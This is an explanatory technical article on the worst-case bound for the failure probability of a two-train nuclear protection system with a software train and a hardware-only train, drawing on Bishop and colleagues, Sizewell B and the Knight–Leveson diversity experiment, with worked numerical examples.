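# Reliability bounds for a one-out-of-two protection system with a software train and a hardware-only train

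## Protection systems, trains and failure on demand

A protection system is equipment that brings a hazardous plant to a safe state when normal operation fails. It works separately from the controls that run the plant day to day. Its sensors measure pressures, temperatures and flows, and its logic compares the readings with preset limits. When a reading goes outside those limits, its actuators override the ordinary controls, for instance by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into a reactor core.

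Many protection systems contain two complete sets of equipment, either of which can make the plant safe on its own. Each set, from sensor to actuator, is called a train (many papers say "channel"). Together the two trains form a one-out-of-two system, which fails only if both trains fail on the same occasion. In some plants, one train runs on software and the other uses only hardware. Engineers usually know how the hardware's chance of failure varies from one kind of emergency to another, but for the software they often have only a single overall figure. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) shows how to use this information to calculate an upper limit on the chance that both trains fail together.

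### Demands, and why the trains differ

A demand is an event in the plant that requires the protection system to act, such as the loss of the grid connection or a rupture in a reactor's primary coolant circuit. Nuclear designers list these initiating events and assign each a maximum rate. The frequency of the accident is that rate multiplied by the probability that the protection fails.

The same product, worked backwards, gives the reliability that the protection must have. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, starts from the harm that an unprotected fault would do and from how often the fault would occur. Say a fault occurs once in ten years, and the accident it could lead to must be rarer than once in a million years. Then the protection may fail on no more than one in 100,000 of these demands. The guide warns against "salami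 slicing", in which an analyst divides one sizeable event frequency among so many component faults that each looks negligible. (ONR keeps the term "protection system" for the part that senses and signals, and calls the whole, actuators included, a "safety system". Bishop and colleagues use "protection system" for the whole.)

For events that occur often, designers add a second train and make it different from the first. A broken coolant pipe changes both temperature and pressure, so one train can measure temperature and the other pressure. A calibration error in the temperature sensors then disables only one train. The trains also have different means of bringing the plant to a safe state, because if both relied on the same valve, a jam in that valve would make both trains fail.

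### Sizewell B

Much of the thinking about such pairs goes back to Sizewell B, a power station in Suffolk. Its primary protection system is computer-based, and its secondary system is hard-wired, meaning that fixed circuits rather than a program carry out its logic. Percival and Bradbury (1992), in *The engineering specification, design and implementation of the Sizewell B reactor*, report that each system has its own plant sensors, logic equipment and switchgear for tripping the reactor (shutting it down), and its own signals for starting emergency safety equipment. The reactor trips if either system calls for a trip.

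According to Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them agree. One faulty channel can therefore neither block a trip nor cause a needless one. The four channels in each system are parts of a single train.

The automatic systems have prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes of an emergency, and the operators cannot override a shutdown during that time, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study-group report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission.

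The primary system's program has about 100,000 lines of code. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) attribute this size to functions beyond the trip itself, such as extensive self-testing of the hardware and management of the redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program this large was free of error. While Nuclear Electric was still building the station, The Independent reported a letter from a professional society that called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of that length. The primary system was therefore given a modest requirement of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues give a requirement of 1 in 10,000 for the simpler secondary system. The primary system's figure covers only failures to trip the reactor and to keep it safe afterwards, and needless trips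 have a separate limit.

In 1989 a minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Of the two, only the software-based primary system therefore provides automatic protection against the rarest faults, and any figure for the pair applies only to the more frequent demands.

Sizewell B is still in service. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, written under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, counts nine operating reactors, including one pressurised water reactor, which is Sizewell B. Newer designs for Britain also pair computerised protection with a non-computerised system. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* includes a Non-Computerised Safety System for the UK EPR reactor alongside its computerised platforms. ONR accepted a hardware-based secondary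 protection system as adequately diverse in its assessment of the UK HPR1000 design.

### The probability of failure on demand

The figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are probabilities of failure on demand, or pfds. A train's pfd is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as the proportion of failures in an imaginary, infinitely long series of independently selected demands. The measure suits equipment that acts rarely. For a control system, which must hold a plant within limits all the time, engineers instead state a rate of failure per hour or year.

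The chance of failure varies from one demand to another, so Bishop and colleagues describe a demand by every condition that affects whether either train succeeds. These conditions include the sequence of sensor readings during the event, the temperature, humidity and radiation around the equipment, and any earthquake that shakes both trains.

No one can estimate a pfd for each demand described in such detail, so the analyst groups them. A demand class is a set of demands on which the hardware has the same pfd, usually because they need the same equipment. Classes that need more equipment have more devices that can fail. If the two trains require different groupings, the analyst divides the demands finely enough that each train's hardware has a single pfd within each class. If that produces too many classes, the analyst can merge some and give the merged class the highest pfd among them, which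 is conservative. The reactor study that prompted the work of Bishop and colleagues needed fewer than 20 classes.

Their paper contains an invented example with six classes of demands. The share of all demands that fall in class i is f(i), and the pfd of the hardware-only train in that class is pY(i).

| Demand class i | Share of demands, f(i) | Pfd of hardware-only train, pY(i) | f(i) × pY(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
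| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.00000009 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.00000072 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0000063 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.000054 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.000045 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.00036 |
| All | 1 | | 0.000466 |

The last column sums to the train's average pfd, which weights the pfd for each class of demand by how often that class occurs. The papers call this the "marginal pfd". Here it is 0.000466, or about 1 in 2,100. The train fails about nineteen times as often on class 1 demands (9 in 1,000), but this barely affects the average because only one demand in 100,000 is in class 1.

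The column of shares is the demand profile, the relative frequencies of the different demands. An average pfd holds only for the profile used to calculate it. If class 4 demands rose from 0.9% to 9% of the total and class 6 shrank by the same amount, the average pfd would rise to about 0.00092, nearly double, although the train had not changed. A test programme has its own demand profile, and if that differs from the profile in operation, the average pfd in the tests can differ from the one in service.

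### A second quantity with the same name

Hardware standards use almost the same term for a different quantity. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, defines an "average probability of failure on demand", written PFDavg. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* compares the two quantities. PFDavg is the equipment's mean unavailability over time, which corresponds to the long-run proportion of time in which the equipment could not do its job if a demand came.

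A valve that maintenance staff test once a year might jam undetected nine months after a test. It would then be out of action for three months, until the next test revealed the fault, and for as long as the test and repair took. All of this downtime counts towards PFDavg, so the calculation needs test intervals, detection times and repair times. If demands arrive independently of the valve's state, the probability that it is unavailable on a random demand equals its average unavailability, and an engineer can use PFDavg as a pfd.

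Software generally fails when a demand starts the program and a mistake in the code produces the wrong result. The program was available until then, so the failure adds nothing to PFDavg. The exceptions are programs that have hung or are still resetting after an earlier demand. These are unavailable for a time, though good design can prevent most such cases. Using PFDavg as the pfd of a software-based train would therefore leave out the failures that make software difficult to assess. In what follows, pfd always means the probability of failure on a random demand.

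### Random failures and design faults

The valve and the program also differ in why they fail. Hardware components wear out, break or suffer temporary disturbances, and they can fail in circumstances where they previously worked. Engineers call these random failures and have long-established ways of calculating their effect.

The usual method is fault tree analysis. The analyst starts with the event to avoid, "the train does not respond to this demand", and works down to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. Each such combination is called a cut set. A cut set is minimal if removing any one failure from it would let the train respond.

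A hypothetical train has four temperature sensors, needs two of them to agree, and must close one valve. Each sensor is dead with probability 0.01 and the valve is jammed with probability 0.0001, all independently. The jammed valve alone is a minimal cut set. So is any group of three dead sensors, because the remaining sensor cannot provide two votes. There are four such groups, each with probability 0.01³ = 0.000001. Adding the five cut sets gives a pfd of 0.000104. (This is very slightly too high because the sum counts overlapping cases more than once.) Another class of demand might require the train to close two such valves, in which case the pfd would be 0.000204. A fault tree for each initiating event thus yields a hardware pfd for each demand class.

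Redundancy makes the sensors' share of the total tiny, as long as they fail independently. A mistake in calibrating all four would matter far more. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, reported that the reliability claimed for the two systems was limited by the rate assigned to common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components at once, rather than by the rate of random failures.

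Software has no parts that wear out and fails only through design faults, which are mistakes in specification, logic or code. If a program fails once on a particular set of inputs and timings, it will fail on them every time until someone corrects the fault. The chance of failure on a random demand is still as meaningful for software as for a valve because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, no one knows which inputs the next demand will bring, or which untried inputs would reveal a fault.

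The software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is hard to estimate separately for each class of demand. A bridge that has carried 10 tonnes will usually carry 9, so one test supports a conclusion about many lighter loads. Software has no equivalent of a lighter load, and a program that handles one set of readings correctly may fail on a very similar set. Two demands that need the same pumps and valves are in the same class for the hardware, but the program may succeed on one and fail on the other. Claims about software therefore tend to rest on how well its makers built and checked it, on its record elsewhere, or on tests sufficient only for an overall figure. This evidence usually supports only an average pfd. Hardware can also contain design faults, especially complex microchips, which behave much like software in this respect.

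In a slightly simplified version of Bishop and colleagues' notation, the train with software is the X-train and the hardware-only train is the Y-train. For each class i, fault trees can give the pfd of the X-train's hardware, pXh(i), and the pfd of the Y-train, pY(i). The software's pfd in that class, pXs(i), is usually unknown, and only its average over all classes is available.

At Sizewell B, one train was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands and the other on no more than 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million for the pair, but this is valid only if the trains fail independently, and demands that are difficult for one are often difficult for the other. A pair cannot fail more often than its better train, so if both trains meet their requirements on the demands they share, an assessor can safely claim 1 in 10,000 without knowing anything else. That is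 a thousand times higher than the figure from multiplication. The remaining question is how far below 1 in 10,000 an assessor may go when the only figure for the software is an average.

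## Why two trains do not fail independently

Multiplying the pfds of two trains is valid only if their failures are statistically independent. Designers work hard to make the trains different and to keep them apart, often with separate design teams, but these measures do not establish that independence.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complained that builders of redundant systems used the word "independent" loosely, assuming that programs developed "independently" would therefore fail "independently". People use the word for three separate claims.

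Independent development means that two teams build their products without communicating, so neither team can pass its mistakes to the other. Mathematical models treat each product as a separate random draw from all the products that a team might have built.

Independence given the demand applies to one particular demand, with all its conditions fixed. If the X-train fails on that demand with probability 0.05 and the Y-train with probability 0.02, independence means that both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Bishop and colleagues consider it a fair assumption if the design rules out one train's failure directly causing the other's.

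Independence over all demands means that the chance of both trains failing on a randomly chosen future demand equals the product of their average pfds. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000 to get a figure for Sizewell B assumes this kind of independence, which does not follow from the other two.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use two coins to illustrate how shared conditions can make events dependent. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. Someone picks one set at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin influences the other, but because both are tossed under the same conditions, a tail on one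 is evidence that the conditions favour tails.

### The covariance formula

The same reasoning gives an exact formula for two trains. Let pX(i) be the pfd of the whole X-train on demand class i, and let PX and PY be the average pfds of the two trains. If the trains fail independently within each class, then

system pfd = Σ f(i) × pX(i) × pY(i),

where Σ means a sum over all classes. The covariance of the two pfds measures whether they tend to be high on the same demands:

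covariance = Σ f(i) × (pX(i) − PX) × (pY(i) − PY).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the system pfd, minus PX × PY twice, plus PX × PY once. Rearranged, this is

system pfd = PX × PY + covariance.

The product of the averages is therefore right only when the covariance is zero. To see how large the error can be otherwise, suppose 99% of demands are easy for both trains and 1% are hard for both.

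| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Pfd of X-train | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.000995 |
| Pfd of Y-train | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.000995 |
| Share × both pfds | 0.00000025 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Each train fails about once in 1,000 demands. If they failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in a million. The actual rate is about 2.5 in 100,000, about 25 times higher, and nearly all of it is covariance. Hard demands cause about half of each train's failures but 99% of the joint failures. If the X-train fails, there is about a 50% chance that the demand is hard, and the chance that the Y-train also fails rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

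If the Y-train has the same pfd, 0.000995, on easy and hard demands, every bracket containing pY(i) − PY is zero. The covariance is therefore zero, and the simple product is correct however much the X-train's pfd varies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, credit this result to Littlewood and Miller.

The result also justifies multiplying the two trains' pfds within a class when one train contains software. The program's behaviour may vary within the class, but the hardware-only train's pfd is constant there, so the two trains still fail independently given the class.

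Covariance can also be negative. If the X-train stays as in the table but the Y-train fails on 0.001 of the easy demands and none of the hard ones, the Y-train's average pfd is 0.00099, almost the same as before. The system pfd is now 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.001, or about 0.5 in a million, roughly half of what multiplication predicts. Such a pair does better than independent trains would because each train is more reliable on the demands where the other is more likely to fail.

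### Three models of coincident failure

Eckhardt and Lee wrote when designers hoped to make software reliable the way they made hardware reliable, by running several versions at once. Their model starts from everyone who might write a program to a given specification. The "intensity" θ of an input is the proportion of these people whose program would fail on it. If a manager picks two of them at random, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, this probability is the square of the average intensity plus the variance of the intensity.

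A variance cannot be negative, so in this model two programs fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low average failure rate does not make failures independent, because even very good programmers can make their few mistakes in the same places.

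They had no data on real intensities, so they invented some. In one case, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. The average pfd is about 2 in 10,000. With majority voting, they needed 17 versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. For a one-out-of-two pair, the same invented figures give a joint pfd of about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times the product of the average pfds.

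R. P. Hughes published a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. In Littlewood's account, Hughes considers identical components, such as two pumps in an emergency cooling system, and asks how their chance of failing varies with their environment, in a broad sense that includes maintenance policy. If one pump fails to start, the environment is probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, every pump fails in one environment in ten and no pump fails in the rest, so the second pump adds nothing. The pair fails with probability 0.1, where independence would give 0.01.

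The mathematics for hardware is nearly the same as for programs, but in practice the variation in pfd is much easier to estimate for hardware. Engineers can collect records from many pumps in a modest number of environments. A software project has two or three versions at most and an enormous number of possible inputs, so the intensities for software remain largely theoretical.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped the assumption that both versions come from the same population. One team must use method A and another method B, for instance with different languages and testing techniques. Each method has its own failure probability on each input, and the covariance between these probabilities replaces the variance. Since a covariance can be negative, this "forced diversity" can in principle make both versions less likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

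Even when it does not, mixing the methods helps. If a and b are the two methods' failure probabilities on some input, then a × b is at most the average of a² and b², because (a − b)² is never negative. Averaged over inputs, a mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the mean of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. An engineer who has no reason to prefer one kind of matched pair to the other should build the mixed one.

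Littlewood applied this to hardware, using a hypothetical record of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. The estimated pfd was 0.0906 for a pair of As, 0.0756 for a pair of Bs and 0.0656 for a mixed pair. The mixed pair was the best of the three, but its pfd was still more than twice the 0.0288 obtained by assuming independence. Littlewood thought negative covariance might be very rare in practice.

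All these results are averages over the products that teams might have built, but a regulator has to judge the pair actually built. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, call the set of inputs on which a program fails its failure region. The joint pfd of two actual programs is the probability that a demand falls where their failure regions overlap. Two programs that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 might have no overlap and never fail together, or might overlap completely, so that the pair is no more reliable than either program alone. Popov and Strigini point out that the average gives little information about how likely a particular pair is to meet its target.

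### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether programmers make mistakes in the same places. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

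Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and any difference from the results of a reference program counted as a failure. The reference program had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. The statistical test gave a score of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

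In the published counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million. Two programs picked at random as a one-out-of-two pair failed together on about 13 in a million, so adding a second version cut failures by a factor of more than 50. If the programs had failed independently, the pair would have failed on only about 0.36 inputs in a million, about 36 times fewer than observed.

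Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. A one-out-of-two system built from these two programs would have been no more reliable than program 8 alone. Program 24 failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia program failed on any of them.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and some came from the same gap in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on each of those 37 occasions.

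### Objections to the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Avizienis was a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs. They argued that the programming had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Their own six-version study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

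Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, which were only a final screen. The students' programs had lower failure rates than any UCLA had published. The UCLA Pascal program had 1,288 lines, so both experiments were small by industrial standards. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left its programmers less room to design their programs differently.

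Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, when quite different faults can also make versions fail on the same input and so cause the system to fail. They found many such cases in their own programs. They could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independent failure.

A later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence. It used 20 programs from four universities, a development method close to UCLA's and 921,000 inputs. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the paper. In a follow-up analysis of the faults from the original experiment, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not reduce correlated failures much.

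The complaint about students has lasted longer. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2026) compares the experiment to psychology studies that generalise from American undergraduates. The question is topical again because language models now write programs cheaply and, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, people have started producing many programs from the same specification.

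The objection matters if someone wants to use the factor of 36 elsewhere. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and no program in the experiment was much longer than 1,000 lines, compared with about 100,000 at Sizewell B. But the experiment tested whether separately developed programs fail independently, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that an assessor cannot assume they do.

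An assessor also cannot easily confirm independence by testing the system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

### Earthquakes and other shared causes

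Two trains can fail together even if they contain no similar mistakes. An earthquake can damage both, and a hot equipment room can weaken both. Bishop and colleagues account for such causes by treating the conditions as part of the demand, so the formula stays the same. Loss of grid power during a severe earthquake is then a different demand from loss of grid power alone. The analyst puts it in its own class and gives both trains a high pfd there, close to 1 if the shock far exceeds what the equipment can withstand.

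Suppose that one demand in 100,000 comes with a severe earthquake, in which each train fails with probability 0.5. On all other demands, the X-train has a pfd of 0.001 and the Y-train 0.0001. The earthquakes raise the average pfds only slightly, to 0.001005 and 0.000105, and the product of these averages is about 1 in 10 million. The actual system pfd is about 2.6 in a million, the sum of 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.5 for the earthquakes and about 0.0000001 for everything else. Earthquakes cause 96% of the joint failures, although an assessor looking only at the two averages would hardly notice their effect.

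Within the earthquake class, the trains still fail independently. For a given amount of shaking, a relay breaking in one train does not make a relay in the other more or less likely to break. This would not be true if a fire spread from one train's cabinet to the other's, because one failure would then cause the other. The method therefore relies on physical separation between the trains.

A common alternative is the beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed from the same cause. Littlewood reports published values between 0.07 and 0.4. With a beta factor of 0.1, two trains that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in 10,000. Nobody knows whether the factor stays constant as equipment improves. If better maintenance mostly removes faults that affect only one train, shared causes account for a larger proportion of the remaining failures,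 and an old beta factor becomes too optimistic. Demand classes avoid this problem because the analyst must state how often each shared cause arises and how it affects each train.

### The covariance that nobody can calculate

For two trains made only of hardware, an assessor can calculate the system pfd directly. Fault trees supply pXh(i) and pY(i) for every class, including those with shared stresses, so the covariance does not need to be estimated separately.

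Software in the X-train adds a term, Σ f(i) × pXs(i) × pY(i), for demands on which the program and the Y-train both fail. If an assessor has only the average of pXs(i) and applies it to every class, the result will be wrong by exactly the covariance between the program's pfd and the Y-train's. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, say that we should normally expect positive correlation between two versions of a program, because some demands are harder than others for everyone who writes the program.

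That reason is weaker when the other train has no program, since a mistake in code and a jammed valve have little in common. It still applies, because a rare and complicated emergency may require more valves to work and may also be the one that the programmers understood least. In the six-class example from Bishop and colleagues, the Y-train's pfd ranges from 0.0004 to 0.009, so its covariance with the software train's pfd could be substantial. The assessor cannot calculate this covariance from an average, but can find its largest possible value by assuming that the program fails where the Y-train is weakest, which is the idea behind worst-case allocation.

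## The worst-case bound and a worked example

Worst-case allocation turns an average pfd for the software into an upper limit for the pair. Assessors had long lacked such a limit. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) wrote that research had found no simple way to set an upper bound on the correlation between the failures of two software channels. In 2004, Bishop and five colleagues, including Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, presented the first form of a bound for the easier case in which one train has no software. Their 2014 paper contains a tighter form with a full proof.

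The case is easier because fault trees give the Y-train's pfd for every class of demands. If the Y-train handles 99.3% of a class, the pair handles at least 99.3% of it, even if the software fails on every demand in that class. The bound comes from finding the pattern of software failures that makes the pair least reliable within these limits.

### Separating the hardware from the software

If the trains fail independently within each class, the system pfd is

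Σ f(i) × pX(i) × pY(i).

The X-train fails when its hardware fails, when its software fails, or when both do, so

pX(i) = pXh(i) + pXs(i) − pXhs(i).

The last term is the probability that hardware and software fail on the same demand. It is subtracted because adding pXh(i) and pXs(i) counts those demands twice.

An assessor is unlikely to have any estimate of pXhs(i). Bishop and colleagues set it to zero, as if the X-train's hardware and software never failed on the same demand. This is conservative because any overlap would make pX(i) smaller. The sum then splits into a hardware term and a software term:

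system pfd ≤ Σ f(i) × pXh(i) × pY(i) + Σ f(i) × pXs(i) × pY(i).

The assessor can calculate the hardware term directly. In the software term, two facts restrict the unknown values of pXs(i). Weighted by the shares of demands, they must add up to the software's average pfd, PXs:

Σ f(i) × pXs(i) = PXs.

Also, no pXs(i) can exceed 1 − pXh(i). If the hardware fails on 0.6% of the demands in a class, and the software never fails on those demands, the software can fail on at most the other 99.4%.

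The remaining problem is to choose the values of pXs(i) that maximize the software term within these restrictions. Since both averages are fixed, this means maximizing the covariance by matching the software's high pfds with the Y-train's.

### Filling the classes in order

Bishop and colleagues picture each demand class as a bin and the software's average pfd as a quantity to share out among the bins. How much a bin can hold depends on how common the class is and how often the X-train's hardware works there:

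r(i) = f(i) × (1 − pXh(i)).

This is the probability that a random demand belongs to class i and the X-train's hardware responds to it correctly. The allocation then takes four steps.

1. Sort the classes by the Y-train's pfd, highest first, and number them in that order.
2. Start with the whole of PXs to share out.
3. Give class 1 as much as it can hold, which is r(1), or everything if PXs is smaller than that. Dividing this amount by f(1) gives pXs(1).
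4. Do the same for class 2 with whatever is left, then class 3, and so on until nothing is left. The software's pfd in all later classes is zero.

Let k be the class in which the supply runs out. In every class before k, the X-train now fails on every demand, through either hardware or software. Class k is usually only partly full, and after it the software never fails. Write H for the hardware term and R for the amount that reaches class k, so that R = PXs − r(1) − … − r(k−1). The bound is

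system pfd ≤ H + r(1) × pY(1) + … + r(k−1) × pY(k−1) + R × pY(k).

This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a sack of limited capacity with powders of different value and wants the total value to be as high as possible. The solution, which George Dantzig published in 1957, is to take all of the powder that is worth most per kilogram, then the next, until the sack is full. In the protection system, the sack's capacity is PXs, the amount of each powder is r(i), and its value per kilogram is pY(i).

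### Why no other allocation gives a higher figure

Take any allocation that breaks this order. Some class i still has room, while a class j with a lower Y-train pfd contains some of the software's failures. Move a small amount d from class j to class i, by lowering pXs(j) by d / f(j) and raising pXs(i) by d / f(i). The software's average pfd stays the same, but the system pfd changes by

d × (pY(i) − pY(j)),

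which is positive. The original allocation was therefore not the worst one. In the six-class example, where the Y-train's pfd is 0.007 in class 3 and 0.0004 in class 6, moving 0.00001 of software pfd from class 6 to class 3 adds 0.066 in a million to the system pfd.

Bishop and colleagues also check the result using the simplex method, a standard procedure for maximising a linear quantity under linear restrictions. They start from the filled allocation and ask whether any permitted change improves on it. A single change can move an amount from a full class to class k, or from class k to an empty class. Either way, the amount moves to a class where the Y-train's pfd is the same or lower, so the total cannot rise. Because the problem is linear, no combination of these changes can raise the total either.

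The argument needs one more step to cover programs whose failures overlap with those of the X-train's hardware. If the software's pfd in class i is higher than 1 − pXh(i), some of its failures must fall on demands that the hardware would have missed anyway, and these add nothing to the system pfd. Moving them to a class where the hardware and software pfds add up to less than 1 would raise the system pfd. Such a class always exists if the average pfds of the X-train's hardware and software add up to no more than 1, a condition that any train worth installing easily meets.

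The bound is thus an exact maximum. If, within each class, the trains fail independently and the Y-train's pfd is constant, a program that fails in this pattern is consistent with everything the assessor knows, so the assessor would need further information to justify a lower figure.

Sometimes more than one pattern reaches the maximum. If two classes have the same Y-train pfd, moving software failures between them changes nothing. Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has four classes:

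| Demand class i | f(i) | pY(i) | pXh(i) | pXs(i), starting with class 1 | pXs(i), starting with class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0006667 | 0.1111111 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The software's average pfd is 0.001. An analyst who assigns this to class 1 first fills that class and has a little left for class 2, but if the analyst starts with class 2, it takes all of it. The system pfd is 28.8 in a million either way, so the order of tied classes does not matter.

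### What the 2014 version tightened

In 2004, Bishop and colleagues let the software's pfd in a class rise to 1, regardless of the hardware's pfd. If the hardware failed on 0.6% of the demands in that class, the X-train's pfd would total 1.006, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They knew that ignoring the overlap between hardware and software failures might make the bound higher than necessary, and said they hoped to present tighter ones. In the 2014 version, the software's pfd in a class can rise only until hardware and software together make the X-train certain to fail.

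For the six-class example, the improvement is tiny, from 7.324 to 7.322 in a million. The improvement is larger when the X-train's hardware is also weak in the Y-train's worst classes. If we treat the X-train figures in the earlier earthquake example as those of the hardware alone, and add software with an average pfd of 0.0001, the 2004 method gives a bound of 7.6 in a million and the 2014 method gives 5.1. The 2004 bound is higher because the X-train's hardware already fails in half of the earthquakes, and the 2004 method counts those demands a second time as software failures.

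The purpose also changed. In 2004 Bishop and colleagues mainly wanted to find how far analysts could underestimate the system pfd by applying the software's average pfd to every class, an error they expected analysts to make. The largest underestimate is the software term under worst-case allocation minus PXs × PY, which is the largest possible covariance. By 2014 they were offering the bound itself as a figure for a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe enough to run.

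### The six-class example in full

The invented example in the 2014 paper has a software pfd of 0.001, about the level required of the computer-based system at Sizewell B. The classes are already in order of the Y-train's pfd. The last column below is the product of f(i), pX(i) and pY(i), which is the amount each class adds to the system pfd. The bottom row has averages for the pfds and totals for the other columns.

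| Demand class i | f(i) | pY(i) | pXh(i) | Worst-case pXs(i) | Resulting pX(i) | Added to system pfd, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 1 | 6.30 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.009 |
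| 6 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| All | 1 | 0.000466 | 0.000136 | 0.001 | 0.001136 | 7.32 |

The allocation starts with 0.001. Class 1 can hold 0.00001 × 0.994 = 0.00000994, which leaves 0.00099006. Class 2 takes 0.00008955 and class 3 takes 0.00089964, which leaves 0.00000087 for class 4 and nothing for classes 5 and 6. The software's pfd for class 4 is therefore 0.00000087 / 0.009, or about 0.0001.

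The resulting system pfd is 7.32 in a million, or about one failure in 137,000 demands. Class 3 accounts for 86% of it. Classes 1 and 2 have higher Y-train pfds, but their demands are so rare that they add little even if the program fails on all of them.

In this worst case, the program fails on practically every demand in classes 1 to 3 and almost never elsewhere. Bishop and colleagues stress that the zeros for classes 5 and 6 result from maximising the system pfd and do not mean the software is perfect there. A real program is unlikely to fail in such a neat pattern, and a few tests on class 3 demands would expose one that did. Evidence about the software in individual classes can therefore lower the bound considerably.

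An analyst who instead used 0.001 as the software's pfd in every class would get a system pfd of 0.68 in a million. The worst case is 10.8 times higher. The lower figure would be safe if the software's pfd did not exceed 0.001 in any class, but 0.001 is an average, so the pfd may be higher in some classes.

Multiplying the two trains' average pfds gives 0.53 in a million. This is too low even if the software's pfd is the same in every class, because it also leaves out the covariance between the two sets of hardware. Both sets have their highest pfds in the rarer classes, so their joint pfd, the hardware term H, is 0.214 in a million, more than three times the product of their averages.

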